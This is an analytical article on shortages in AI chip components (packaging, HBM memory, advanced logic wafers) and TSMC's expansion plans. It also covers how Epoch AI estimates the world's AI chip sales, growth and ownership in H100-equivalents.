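No supplier publishes how much of its output ends up in accelerators. Epoch AI therefore estimates the world's supply of each component and how much of it went into accelerators from the four largest designers: Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon.

Epoch AI bases its logic estimate on TSMC's revenue. In the last quarter of 2025, TSMC earned $8.01 billion from 3-nanometre wafers, which at $20,000 each is about 400,000 wafers. TSMC has about 90% of the world's capacity at this level, so the world total is about 445,000. SemiAnalysis had a similar estimate for TSMC alone, 385,000. For HBM, Epoch AI divides a supplier's revenue by its market share and checks the result against Micron's figures for the whole market, $18 billion in 2024 and $35 billion in 2025. For packaging, it draws a straight line between analysts' estimates of year-end capacity.

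To estimate demand, Epoch AI infers the number of chips from the companies' revenue and shifts the estimate earlier by the number of weeks production takes. It adds chips that the companies had made but not sold. Then it multiplies the number of each type of chip by the silicon, packaging area and memory that each one uses. It runs the calculation many times with different values for the uncertain inputs.

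By this estimate, the four designers used over 90% of the world's CoWoS capacity and HBM in 2025, but only about 12% of its advanced logic wafers (those made on 3- to 5-nanometre processes). The more detailed methodology gives slightly lower shares of 87% for CoWoS, 90% for HBM and 10% for logic. The two logic shares differ mostly because the 12% figure is based on a total supply of 3.2 to 3.5 million wafers and the 10% figure on about 3.8 million. In both cases, AI chips used roughly 400,000 wafers.

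Several outside figures are close to these estimates. TrendForce, a market research firm, put Nvidia's share of HBM in 2025 at 68%, compared with Epoch AI's 69%. In 2025 Nvidia wrote off $1.9 billion of H20 chips that it could no longer sell to China. Dividing this by Epoch AI's estimated cost per H20 gives 600,000 to 700,000 chips, the same range as independent reports. The figures for Google differ more. JP Morgan estimated that Google's partner Broadcom used 96,000 packaging wafers in 2025, while Epoch AI estimates 81,000 for Google's chips. Part of the gap may be chips that Broadcom makes for other customers.

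Epoch AI also converts the components into money:

| Component | 2024, $ billion | 2025, $ billion |
|---|---|---|
| HBM | 12.1 | 31.5 |
| CoWoS packaging | 4.0 | 8.3 |
| Logic dies | 3.1 | 7.0 |
| Other parts of the chip | 2.8 | 5.3 |
| Total | 22.0 | 52.1 |

Memory accounted for about $19 billion of the $30 billion increase. Epoch AI estimates that its share of component spending rose from 52% in the first quarter of 2024 to 63% in the last quarter of 2025. If only the cost of memory is uncertain, the ranges for the two quarters are 48% to 56% and 60% to 67%. If the estimates of all other costs are also wrong in the opposite direction, the ranges widen to 42% to 62% and 54% to 73%, which overlap. Memory's share very likely rose, but the size of the rise is less certain.

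Nvidia's spending on high-bandwidth memory nearly tripled in 2025, from $8.4 billion to $24.3 billion, while the whole market doubled. The main reason is that each chip carries more memory. An H100 has 80 gigabytes and a B300 has 288.

### Packaging first, then memory

Packaging was the first component to run short. It was already holding back production in 2023, according to CNAS, when TSMC had little CoWoS capacity because few products had needed it. TSMC does not publish the capacity, but Epoch AI has collected analysts' estimates:

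| End of year | CoWoS wafers per month |
|---|---|
| 2023 | 13,000–16,000 |
| 2024 | 35,000–40,000 |
| 2025 | 65,000–75,000 |
| 2026 (forecast) | 90,000–110,000 |

Capacity more than doubled in 2024, but the four designers still used 98% of it in the last quarter of that year and 99% in the first quarter of 2025. Their share then fell to 83% in the second quarter and was about 85% for the rest of 2025. Epoch AI warns that the figure for early 2025 is fragile, since in many runs of its simulation the designers use more capacity than existed. But Wei was saying publicly that CoWoS was sold out, so there is little doubt about the shortage.

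Memory supply tightened as packaging shortages eased. The four designers used 64% to 68% of the world's HBM during 2024, about 85% in the first quarter of 2025 and 97% in the last. Their share rose at first because the market lost many Chinese buyers, not because HBM was growing scarcer. Chinese companies had stockpiled HBM before the United States restricted its export in December 2024. Samsung alone shipped them an estimated 7 million stacks that month, worth about $1.4 billion, in a quarter when the entire market was $7.5 billion. Much of the supply that had gone to China then became available to American designers. In the second half of 2025 their new chips used that supply too, and SK Hynix and Micron had sold everything they could make that year.

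CNAS reports that AI companies were more often short of electric power for their data centres than of chips in 2024 and 2025, but that chip production became the tighter constraint in 2026.

Packaging has also become scarce again. In May 2026 CNAS counted logic wafers and memory as the tightest components and cited SemiAnalysis's description of CoWoS as "tight but easing". Two months later, Wei said TSMC's packaging capacity was so tight that it was limiting his customers' growth. He welcomed a competing technology from Intel because it would let TSMC sell more wafers. In October he said CoWoS still could not fully meet demand despite large yearly expansions, according to NOWnews' *台積電法說會重點一次看！營收、獲利單季新高 德州擴廠有新進展* (2026).

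Larger packages help explain why so much new capacity has not been enough. Epoch AI estimates a package's size from the area of its dies plus 121 square millimetres for each memory stack. By that measure, an H200 takes up about 1,540 square millimetres and a Blackwell chip about 2,570, or two thirds more. TSMC's capacity in wafers grew by a factor of 1.9 during 2025. If TSMC had switched all of it from H200s to Blackwell chips, the number of packages would have risen by only about a tenth, although each one would have been much faster.

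TSMC now produces packages 5.5 times the reticle limit and plans a version 14 times the limit for 2028, with room for 20 memory stacks, according to 周 (2026), in *台積電法說四大焦點 穩定軍心*. At most five of these larger packages would fit on a wafer.

### Why logic could grow faster, and why it no longer can

Fast growth was much easier because AI used only a small share of the world's logic wafers. By Epoch AI's figures, the number of wafers used for the four designers' chips rose about 2.2-fold, from roughly 180,000 in 2024 to 380,000 in 2025. With a tenth of the world's supply, the designers could have kept up that pace for three more years before using all of it, even if nobody had built another factory. They already used nearly nine tenths of the packaging supply, so there they could grow only as fast as TSMC added capacity.

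AI chip designers still had to take wafers from other customers, because TSMC's advanced factories were busy making chips for phones, computers and networks. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) explains that they could usually outbid those customers. For example, doubling the wafer price would add about $430 to the cost of an H100, a $34,000 product. A maker of cheap phones could not absorb a similar increase so easily.

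However, buyers could not get unlimited capacity by paying more. CNAS reports that TSMC reserves some for customers with a long record of reliable orders, such as Apple, even when they pay less. Customers whose demand TSMC trusts least may therefore wait longest.

By 2026 much of this room to grow was gone. The overall share is misleading because it combines 3-, 4- and 5-nanometre wafers, while the newest accelerators all need the 3-nanometre process. Nvidia's Hopper and Blackwell chips used versions of the 5-nanometre process, but Rubin and Google's latest TPUs use 3 nanometres. If all 380,000 wafers of 2025 had been made with the newer process, they would have taken up 27% of that year's world output of 3-nanometre wafers. Another 2.2-fold increase in wafer use would have brought this close to 60%. Apple was already using more 3-nanometre wafers than all four AI designers combined.

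AI has also increased demand for other chips from the same factories. Wei said in July that AI agents were creating more work for data-centre CPUs, nearly all of which come from companies that use TSMC.

The factories had little spare capacity to meet this demand. According to CNAS, TSMC was using about 70% of its 3-nanometre capacity in early 2025. Since late 2025 it has used close to 100%, and sometimes more, partly because it has postponed maintenance to keep the machines running. TSMC reportedly turned down requests from Nvidia and Broadcom for more capacity. Customers have booked its entire 2-nanometre capacity through 2028.

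TSMC is nevertheless making more wafers before the new factories open, by converting 5-nanometre equipment to the 3-nanometre process and shifting work between factories. The 3-nanometre process supplied 25% of its wafer revenue in the first quarter of 2026 and 33% in the third, when it became the largest source, 周 reports. If wafers still bring in about 85% of TSMC's revenue, as they did in late 2025, its quarterly 3-nanometre sales rose from $8 billion to about $13 billion over that period. Higher prices may explain part of the increase, but TSMC must also have shipped considerably more wafers.

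### TSMC's new factories

The 2026 shortage goes back to decisions made several years earlier. TSMC's capital spending fell from about $36 billion in 2022 to about $30 billion in each of the next two years, just as demand for AI chips rose sharply after the release of ChatGPT. In October 2025 the company expected to spend $40 billion to $42 billion that year, according to Futu (2025). It first budgeted $52 billion to $56 billion for 2026, then in July raised that to between $60 billion and $64 billion.

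CNAS attributes the earlier caution to the chip shortage during the COVID-19 pandemic, when customers ordered more than they needed to make sure of getting enough, and manufacturers built too much capacity in response. Wei still worries about this. In July he said every customer tells him the truth about its demand, but "all the truth together is not a truth". Several companies may be counting on winning the same business, in which case their forecasts cannot all come true. TSMC therefore checks the progress of its customers' data centres, including their buildings and racks, to make sure its chips will not end up in storage.

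About 70% to 80% of TSMC's 2026 budget is for advanced processes. Another 10% to 20% is for packaging, testing, mask making and other items. In July the company also raised its planned spending in Arizona by $100 billion, to $265 billion, but gave no timetable.

By October it had nearly 20 factory projects under way. It plans to build 13 factories for advanced chips and packaging in Taiwan over the next several years and another five or six abroad. In the past it usually had four or five under construction at once, according to SMM's *TSMC Q3 Profit Surges 69%, Beating Expectations Amid Rising AI Investment Concerns*. The company's remarks to investors that month, in the transcript published by 张 (2026), in *台积电法说会*, include these dates for new 3-nanometre production:

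| Factory | Start of volume production |
|---|---|
| Tainan, Taiwan | First half of 2027 |
| Arizona, second factory | Third quarter of 2027 |
| Tainan, additional factory | First half of 2028 |
| Japan, second factory | 2028 |

TSMC does not normally add capacity to a process after reaching its original target, but it is doing so with these factories. The Tainan factory it announced in October will not contribute until 2028, which shows how slowly supply can respond. TSMC expects to more than double annual capacity in 2027 for its 2-nanometre process, which entered volume production in late 2025. It is also considering a site in Texas and has discussed working with Elon Musk's planned Terafab factory there, on the condition that TSMC runs it, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC evaluating Texas production, cooperation with Terafab* (2026).

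TSMC reported in October that quarterly revenue had risen 41% from a year earlier to $46.7 billion, and it raised its forecast for 2026 revenue growth to 44%. It left its capital budget unchanged and expects to spend significantly more from 2026 to 2028 than in the previous three years, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC raises 2026 sales growth forecast to 44%, leaves capex unchanged* (2026).

TSMC had spent $40.6 billion by the end of September, Market Business News reported. To reach the bottom of its budget range, it would have to spend more than $19 billion in the last quarter, 40% more than in the third. The supply of manufacturing equipment could be an obstacle. In July the chief financial officer, Wendell Huang, did not expect bottlenecks in the expansion. In October he described the supply of equipment as tight, though he said TSMC had prepared early.

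Analysts expect the budget to grow again in 2027, to $75 billion on average. Goldman Sachs expects $85 billion and UBS $90 billion.

### Memory makers and long-term orders

Memory makers have had even more reason to be careful. Their business goes through booms and busts because factories ordered when prices are high often open after demand has fallen. More than 20 significant producers competed in the 1990s, but only three main ones remain. When they lost money on memory in 2023 and 2024, they cut their investment in new factories.

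TrendForce reported in March that chipmakers in Asia, including TSMC and the memory companies, planned to invest $136 billion in 2026, 25% more than in 2025. Customers have reportedly offered to finance SK Hynix's new production lines and even its lithography machines, according to Epoch AI. But new memory factories take years to build, and Epoch AI expects the memory shortage to last through 2027. SK Hynix's chief executive has said it could continue until 2030.

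Until then, manufacturers can produce more HBM mainly by making less of other kinds of memory. CNAS reports that HBM takes three to four times as many wafers per gigabyte as ordinary working memory (DRAM). Each gigabyte of HBM that a manufacturer adds by switching existing wafers therefore replaces three or four gigabytes of ordinary memory. The industry also used to increase output by fitting more bits on each wafer, but progress in memory density has stalled over the past decade.

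Nvidia has responded by placing orders far in advance. Its supply commitments, meaning the components and manufacturing capacity it has agreed to buy, stood at $119 billion at the end of April 2026, $279 billion in July and $390 billion in late October. The company attributed the latest increase mainly to memory contracts that run for several years. Tom's Hardware gives this schedule, in which Nvidia's fiscal years end in late January:

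| Period | Commitments due, $ billion |
|---|---|
| Rest of fiscal 2027 (to January 2027) | 69 |
| Fiscal 2028 | 203 |
| Fiscal 2029 | 92 |
| Fiscal 2030 and later | 26 |

The commitments for fiscal 2028 average about $51 billion a quarter. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia spent $13.4 billion on chip components in the last quarter of 2025. The two figures are not fully comparable, because prices have risen and the commitments probably also cover parts outside the accelerator package. Still, Nvidia appears to be preparing for a large increase in production.

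Contracts like these make it safer for a supplier to build a factory because they pass much of the risk to Nvidia. If demand for AI falls before 2028, Nvidia will still have to buy components it may not need, or pay to get out of the contracts. Nvidia has also said it may pay suppliers in advance to speed up their expansion. But large commitments by one buyer can leave less for the others. Nvidia's share of the world's HBM had already risen from 46% in 2024 to 69% in 2025, before it signed most of these contracts.

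### What scarcity did to prices

Memory prices have risen the most. According to CNAS, some DRAM prices rose by more than 600% in 2025, and prices for the flash memory used in storage rose by more than 300%. In October 2026, Samsung forecast that its quarterly operating profit would be more than 780% higher than a year earlier (The Straits Times, *Taiwan chip giant TSMC says net profit hit record in third quarter*, 2026). Consumers also bear some of the cost, and analysts cited by CNAS expected the personal computer market to shrink by 11% and the smartphone market by 13% in 2026.

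TSMC has raised its prices less. Wei joked in July that he envied a memory company's gross margin (the share of revenue left after production costs), which was 86% compared with TSMC's 68%. But he said his customers could not survive a fourfold or fivefold price increase.

Nvidia has so far absorbed much of the extra cost to honour the prices it had agreed with customers. It expects its gross margin to fall from 74.8% to between 71% and 72% in the quarter ending in January 2027. It plans to introduce new prices in the following fiscal year.

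Computing normally gets cheaper, so an old chip should lose value when better ones arrive. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that performance per dollar improves by about 30% a year. If rents followed that trend, an H100 would rent for 77% of its original rate after one year (1 / 1.3) and 46% after three.

CNAS, using data from SemiAnalysis and the price-tracking company Silicon Data, found that renting an H100 cost more in spring 2026 than it had several years earlier, even though newer Blackwell chips had been on the market for more than a year. Rents for Blackwell chips rose too. Silicon Data's index for the B200 rose about 15%, from about $4.40 an hour in January 2026 to $5.04 in mid-March.

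CNAS uses the shortage to argue against selling chips to China, but the price data come from companies with no obvious stake in that argument. The rents are also what one would expect in a shortage, because a faster chip lowers the rent of an older one only if customers can get enough of the faster one, and in 2026 many could not.

Some of the increase in H100 rents may reflect a shortage of data centres with enough power, as well as a shortage of chips, because a company that rents an H100 also pays for the building, cooling and power connection. Owners now have a reason to keep old hardware running. Meta has said it will use some of its older data centres for longer than planned because it cannot buy new servers fast enough.

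## How many AI chips exist, and how outsiders estimate it

Chip designers publish their revenue every quarter but rarely the number of AI chips they have sold, so outsiders have to infer that number from revenue, reported prices and occasional remarks by executives. Epoch AI does this for six designers: Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD, Huawei and Cambricon, a smaller Chinese company. It estimates that by the end of 2025 they had sold chips with the combined computing power of about 20 million H100s, more than half of it during that year. The estimate leaves out gaming cards and smaller lines of AI chips, such as Intel's Gaudi and the chips Meta and Microsoft design for themselves. These smaller lines probably make up less than 10% of the world's AI computing power.

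### Converting chips into H100-equivalents

In Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, a chip's value in H100-equivalents is its peak dense speed at 8 bits divided by the H100's, which is 1,979 trillion operations per second. A B200 performs 5,000 trillion, so it counts as 2.5 H100s. These are the values for some widely sold chips, with estimated prices:

| Chip | H100-equivalents per chip | Price per chip, $ |
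|---|---|---|
| Nvidia A100 | 0.32 | 10,000–15,000 |
| Nvidia H100 and H200 | 1.0 | 22,000–35,000 |
| Nvidia H20 (for China) | 0.15 | 10,000–15,000 |
| Nvidia B200 | 2.5 | 33,000–42,000 |
| Nvidia B300 | 2.5 | 38,000–49,000 |
| AMD MI300X | 1.3 | 10,000–15,000 |
| Google TPU v6e | 0.93 | 3,400–5,000 |
| Google TPU v7 (Ironwood) | 2.3 | 9,800–14,700 |
| Amazon Trainium2 | 0.66 | about 4,000 |
| Huawei Ascend 910C | 0.77 | about 20,000 |

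Google's and Amazon's chip prices look low partly because the companies design the chips themselves and pay only their suppliers. Nvidia's customers also pay Nvidia's profit on chips such as the B200, which costs only about $6,400 to make.

The H100-equivalent has the weaknesses of any peak figure. An H200 counts as one H100, although its better memory lets it generate far more text. A B300 counts the same as a B200, although it is 1.5 times as fast at 4 bits. The choice of number format also matters for Rubin, which is worth 8.8 H100s at 8 bits but only 4 at 16 bits. Epoch AI argues that the choice seldom matters because halving the bits usually doubles the speed of every chip, which was true of Nvidia's chips up to the B200. As Rubin sales grow, the world's capacity in H100-equivalents will rise much faster than its capacity for 16-bit work.

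### From revenue to chips

For Nvidia, the calculation for each quarter and each chip model is

chips sold = computing revenue × share from hardware × share from this model / average price

Nvidia divides its data-centre revenue into computing and networking. Computing brought in about $264 billion from February 2022 to October 2025. Epoch AI subtracts the few percent of this that came from software and cloud services.

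The split by model relies mostly on what Nvidia tells investors. In the quarter that ended in January 2025, it reported $11 billion of Blackwell revenue, about a third of data-centre sales. A quarter later it said Blackwell made up nearly 70% of computing revenue. Sometimes the figures for one chip allow a direct calculation. Nvidia sold $4.6 billion of H20s in the spring of 2025, which at $11,400 each is about 400,000 chips.

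Prices are the weakest part of the method for Nvidia. The company publishes no list price for most of these chips, and large customers negotiate. It also sells some chips inside complete servers. By one estimate, an eight-GPU H100 server costs 38% more than the eight GPUs alone, so dividing server revenue by the price of a bare chip overcounts the chips. The effect on the total is smaller because other companies assemble most of the servers. The non-GPU parts of Nvidia's servers probably brought in less than 10% of its data-centre revenue in 2023.

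Nvidia sells Blackwell GPUs mostly in racks of 72. SemiAnalysis estimated a price of $3.2 million to $3.5 million per rack, or $44,000 to $49,000 per GPU, while the bank HSBC estimated $2.6 million, or $36,000 per GPU. These prices include networking equipment, which Nvidia reports separately, so Epoch AI's price range for the B200 starts below HSBC's per-GPU figure and ends below SemiAnalysis's.

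### Two totals from Nvidia

In late 2025 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said the company had sold 4 million Hopper GPUs (H100s and H200s) outside China for $100 billion, or $25,000 each. These totals can be used to check the method. Epoch AI splits Nvidia's reported revenue by model and attributes about $126 billion to Hopper. At $25,000 per chip, that would mean 5 million chips, which Huang is unlikely to have rounded down to 4 million. With somewhat higher prices, falling from about $30,700 in 2023 to $25,600 in 2025, the result is 4.3 million.

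The remaining gap in revenue has several possible causes. Huang may have rounded, and he may have left out the other parts of complete servers. Epoch AI also counts sales of the L40, a cheaper data-centre chip, as Hopper revenue, but one analyst expected only $2 billion to $3 billion of L40 sales in 2023.

The close match on the number of chips is weaker confirmation than it appears, because Epoch AI had already raised its price estimates partly in response to Huang's figures. Epoch AI's *Changelog* also describes a programming error that made the prices for 2024 and 2025 too high. Correcting it pushed the estimate of Hopper chips above Nvidia's total, so Epoch AI raised its price assumptions, which almost cancelled the correction. The match therefore shows that the revenue, prices and unit count can fit together, but it does not test the prices independently.

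Huang's other total was 6 million Blackwell GPUs shipped by October 2025, again outside China. He was counting dies, as Nvidia did for part of that year, and each chip has two, so his total equals 3 million chips. Epoch AI estimates 2.54 million, made up of 1.6 million B200s and 0.94 million B300s.

A gap of 15% is harder to explain. The more plausible of two explanations is that Blackwell chips sold for less on average than Epoch AI's figure of about $39,000. If the Blackwell revenue is right, 3 million chips would have sold for about $33,000 each, at the very bottom of the range for a B200. Nvidia also sold some cheaper versions, which the model prices as if they were the rack versions. The model may also assign too much revenue to Hopper and too little to Blackwell, but that is unlikely to explain the whole gap. At $39,000 each, another 460,000 Blackwell chips would bring in $18 billion,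 about as much as the model assigns to all Hopper chips sold in the first ten months of 2025.

### Google and Amazon

Google's TPUs take more steps to estimate because Google buys them for its own data centres and reports no revenue from selling them. Epoch AI starts with Broadcom, which turns Google's designs into finished chips. Broadcom had $12.2 billion of AI chip revenue in its 2024 fiscal year and said that 65% to 70% came from custom accelerators, or $8 billion to $8.5 billion. Meta, the other large customer, reported spending about $1 billion with Broadcom, which leaves $7 billion to $7.5 billion for Google. The same method gives about $12 billion for 2025, but the split between customers is less certain.

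There is no public price for a TPU, so Epoch AI adds up the cost of its dies, memory and packaging and then adds Broadcom's profit:

price = production cost / (1 − gross margin)

Analysts and Broadcom's remarks suggest a gross margin between 50% and 65%. A chip that costs $1,000 to make would sell for $2,000 at a 50% margin and $2,860 at a 65% margin, so the same revenue would mean 43% more chips at the lower margin.

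The mix of models matters even more for computing power, because a TPU v7 has more than ten times the computing power of the older v5e. In January 2026, after experts suggested that Google switches to new models faster than Epoch AI had assumed, Epoch AI raised its estimate of the number of TPUs by 5% and its estimate of their computing power by 36%.

The largest known error in these estimates was for Amazon's Trainium2 chips. Epoch AI first estimated that Amazon had received about 2.5 million by the end of 2025, and noted in its sales data that it was "relatively confident" the total exceeded 2 million. In February 2026 Amazon announced that it had 1.4 million. Epoch AI had relied mainly on satellite images and company statements about two Amazon data centres that serve Anthropic. Together, the two sites held about a million of the chips. To estimate the world total, Epoch AI had to guess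 how much of Anthropic's Trainium2 capacity was at those sites and how much of Amazon's total went to Anthropic.

The correction removed 1.1 million chips, equivalent to only about 0.7 million H100s, or roughly 4% of the world total. Errors in the estimate for a single designer other than Nvidia or Google usually have a limited effect on the total.

### Huawei and Cambricon

Epoch AI has no revenue model for Huawei and instead combines other analysts' estimates, which vary widely. For 2025, SemiAnalysis projected about 800,000 Ascend chips, most of them the newer 910C. The research firm Bernstein expected 700,000, split evenly between the 910C and the older 910B. The US Commerce Department estimated 200,000, perhaps because it counted only chips made entirely in China. Earlier in the period, Huawei also used logic dies from TSMC and imported memory.

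Epoch AI estimates 800,000 Huawei chips, equivalent to 530,000 H100s, with a 90% interval of 450,000 to 620,000 H100-equivalents. The Commerce Department's count of 200,000 chips would equal only about 150,000 H100s even if all of them were 910Cs. The interval therefore reflects uncertainty around the higher estimates and practically rules out the lowest one. In its data, Epoch AI calls its intervals for the number of Huawei chips "relatively unprincipled".

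Estimating chip numbers is easier when a company publishes unit sales, as Cambricon does. It reported selling 117,436 chips across all its products in 2025. Nearly all the revenue came from its data-centre chip, the Siyuan 590, and the rest came from small embedded chips that sold for about $65 each. Epoch AI estimates the number of embedded chips from their revenue and subtracts it from the total, which leaves about 110,000 Siyuan 590s. Each is equivalent to about a quarter of an H100, so Cambricon's sales for the year amount to fewer than 30,000 H100-equivalents.

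### What a 90% interval means

In most of the intervals in Epoch AI's sales data, the top is about twice the bottom. With a central estimate of 1 million chips, for example, the interval might run from 700,000 to 1.4 million. To calculate an interval, Epoch AI runs its model many times, each time picking a different price, revenue share and product mix from the ranges it considers plausible. It then drops the lowest 5% and the highest 5% of the results. If the ranges are right, there is a 5% chance that the true number is above the interval and a 5% chance that it is below.

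The width of an estimate's interval depends on how much the chip's designer has disclosed. For the third quarter of 2024, Epoch AI's interval for Nvidia's H100 and H200 is 676,000 to 930,000 chips, so the upper bound is 1.4 times the lower. For Google's new TPU v7 a year later, the interval is 24,000 to 78,000, and the upper bound is more than three times the lower.

These intervals depend partly on the modeller's judgement and cover only the errors the modeller has thought of, unlike an opinion poll's margin of error, which follows from the sample size. This is a problem even for Nvidia, as its Blackwell chips show. Adding up the top of every quarterly interval gives 2.97 million chips by October 2025, just below the 3 million implied by Huang's statement. If Huang had rounded up from 5.5 million dies, or 2.75 million chips, the true number would fall within the range, but only near the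 top.

Adding up the estimates for each chip designer reduces the uncertainty if their errors are unrelated, because an overestimate for one designer can offset an underestimate for another. But Nvidia accounts for over 60% of the total, so an error that affects all of its estimated chip prices would remain in the sum.

### Sold, delivered and running

A chip can be sold months before anyone uses it. Nvidia books the revenue when it delivers to its immediate customer, often a company that assembles servers. That company then builds the server and ships it to the owner, who installs it in a data centre with enough power and cooling. CoreWeave said in May 2025 that installation took about three months, but late that year it said installation took only weeks.

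Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates the number of running chips from the number sold some time earlier. If chips start running one quarter after they are sold, about 16 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025 were running. If they take two quarters, about 12 million were. The extra quarter makes a large difference because the total was growing so fast. A total that triples every year was 76% as large three months ago (3 to the power of −1/4) and 58% as large six months ago.

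The sales data leave out chips that a designer has made but not sold, and they still include chips that owners have retired. Epoch AI expects that retirements have had little effect on the total so far, since most of the chips are less than two years old.

Electric power is another measure of the total. The first version of the sales data, released on January 8, 2026 (The Decoder, *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*), showed more than 15 million H100-equivalents with a combined rated power of over 10 gigawatts. Data centres need roughly twice the rated power of their chips, because servers, networks and cooling also use electricity.

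Counting data centers could eventually provide an independent check on the estimate based on chip sales. By September 2026, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* covered 86 sites with an estimated 44% of the world's AI computing power. But that share depends on the sales estimate, so the survey can't yet confirm the total.

### How fast capacity has grown

Epoch AI estimates that the world's total AI computing capacity has grown by a factor of 3.3 a year since 2022, with a 90% interval of 2.7 to 4.1, which corresponds to a doubling time of 6 to 8 months. It gets this figure by fitting an exponential trend to the computing power sold each quarter. Total capacity grows at the same rate as sales in the long run if sales grow at a steady rate.

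According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, sales of new capacity grew about sixfold in 2023, when H100 production took off, and then 2.5-fold a year. The 3.3-fold figure averages both periods, so 2.5 is the better guide to recent growth. After such a slowdown, the accumulated total keeps growing faster than sales for a while, and it still roughly tripled in 2025. Sales growth may have slowed further, but Epoch AI does not find the signs of this statistically significant and notes that they may reflect a lull before Rubin.

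An earlier Epoch AI estimate put growth much lower, at a factor of 2.3 a year since 2019. It included only Nvidia's chips, covered a period that began three years earlier, and measured the accumulated total instead of quarterly sales. It was also made when Hopper chips were 77% of Nvidia's total, before Blackwell replaced them in new sales.

The newer data make it possible to see which of these differences matters most. These are Nvidia's estimated sales in the second quarter of each year:

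| Year | Chips sold | H100-equivalents sold | H100-equivalents per chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 226,000 | 71,000 | 0.32 |
| 2023 | 274,000 | 212,000 | 0.77 |
| 2024 | 873,000 | 682,000 | 0.78 |
| 2025 | 1,032,000 | 1,897,000 | 1.84 |

Nvidia's sales in H100-equivalents grew by a factor of 3.0 a year over this period. Leaving out the other designers therefore explains only a small part of the difference between 2.3 and 3.3. Most of the difference must come from including the slower years before 2022 and from using the accumulated total, which rises more slowly when sales surge.

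Epoch AI's data for designers other than Nvidia and Google begin only in 2024, which makes growth look slightly faster than it was. Epoch AI considers the effect minimal because these designers made up less than 10% of production when they were first included.

Extrapolating from these growth rates gives a reasonable rough estimate of around 40 million H100-equivalents sold by the autumn of 2026. Roughly 16 million had been sold by September 2025. If the world's 8-bit capacity grew by a factor of 2.6 over the following year, as Epoch AI's November figure suggests, the total reached about 42 million. Starting instead from the 4 million sold in the last quarter of 2025, and assuming quarterly sales grew at 2.5 times a year, gives a total of about 39 million.

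It probably includes few Rubin chips, because Nvidia had booked no Rubin revenue by the end of July and made its first large Rubin sales in the following quarter.

### How much of the growth comes from better chips

Total computing power is the number of chips multiplied by the speed of each, so their growth factors multiply as well. To divide the growth into shares, one has to compare logarithms. With Epoch AI's growth factor of 1.36 a year for 16-bit speed, the share of better chips in the growth of new capacity is

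ln 1.36 / ln 3.3 = 0.307 / 1.194 = 26%

By this calculation, better chips account for about a quarter of the growth. The remaining factor of 2.4 a year (3.3 / 1.36) comes from additional chips and from matrix units and shorter number formats, which the 1.36 mostly leaves out.

Nvidia's sales suggest that better chips account for a larger share of the growth in total computing power, 54%. From 2022 to 2025, the number of chips grew by a factor of 1.66 a year and the computing power per chip by a factor of 1.80. Shorter number formats don't affect this result, because the A100, Hopper and Blackwell chips all run twice as fast at 8 bits as at 16. The 1.80 is much higher than 1.36 because it includes matrix units and reflects what customers bought.

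However, part of the gain per chip comes from Blackwell's additional die. When dies are counted instead of packages, the number grew by a factor of 1.95 a year and the speed of each by 1.53. The share of growth in total computing power that comes from better chips then falls to 39%. An estimate of a quarter is still probably too low for Nvidia, but the share depends on whether a package with twice the silicon counts as one better chip or as two chips.

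In the annual figures, growth also alternates between more chips and better chips. From 2022 to 2023 the number of chips rose by only a fifth, while the average chip's performance more than doubled as customers moved from the A100 to the H100. The next year, Nvidia sold three times as many chips, but the average chip hardly changed. With Blackwell, the gain again came mainly from better chips.

Google has gone through a similar change. Epoch AI's *AI chips* estimates that Broadcom shipped about 800,000 TPUs in the third quarter of 2026, equivalent to 2 million H100s. In the same quarter of 2025, it shipped an estimated 780,000 TPUs, equivalent to 0.8 million H100s. Nearly all the growth in computing power came from newer TPU models.

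Growth in computing capacity can also be split between higher spending and better performance per dollar. If new capacity grows by a factor of 2.5 a year and performance per dollar by Epoch AI's figure of 1.49, spending on chips must grow by a factor of about 1.7 (2.5 / 1.49). That is close to the 70% annual growth in capital spending by the largest data-centre owners. By this measure, better performance per dollar explains about 44% of the growth since 2024, and higher spending explains the rest. Performance per dollar was almost flat until mid-2024, then roughly doubled as buyers switched to Blackwell.

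### Who owns the chips

Epoch AI estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google was the largest owner, with about 5 million H100-equivalents, a quarter of the world total. TPUs accounted for almost 4 million of these. Meta owned about 2.3 million H100-equivalents.

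Estimates of who owns the chips are less certain than estimates of total sales. Nvidia has said that its four or five largest customers bring in about half of its data-centre revenue. To divide that half among them, Epoch AI uses analysts' estimates and adjusts them to fit each company's capital spending. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* explains that two companies' estimated ranges for Nvidia chips may overlap only because Nvidia's total sales are uncertain. A higher total would raise both companies' figures, so it could still be fairly certain which company owns more.

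Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the total at the end of 2025, less than any one of the largest American owners, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). During that year Huawei overtook Nvidia as the main source of computing power in China, at least on paper. A separate analysis of customs records found that about 10% of the computing power sold since 2022 went to China and 72% to the United States. That analysis counts chips by country, while the ownership data count them by company, so an American company's data centre in Malaysia belongs to the American share only in the ownership data.

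The 5% excludes smuggled chips and computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad. In 2024 and 2025, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Epoch AI considers this gap consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggling. At about $30,000 per chip, that would be roughly 100,000 chips. If these were H100s, they would raise China's total of about 1 million H100-equivalents by about a tenth. Smuggling through other countries would add more, but China would need millions more chips to come close to the American companies.

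### Who uses them

Many of the owners rent their chips out. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use, while Google DeepMind has to share Google's chips with cloud customers, search and advertising. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives these estimates for December 2025:

| Developer | H100-equivalents in use | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 |
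| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 |

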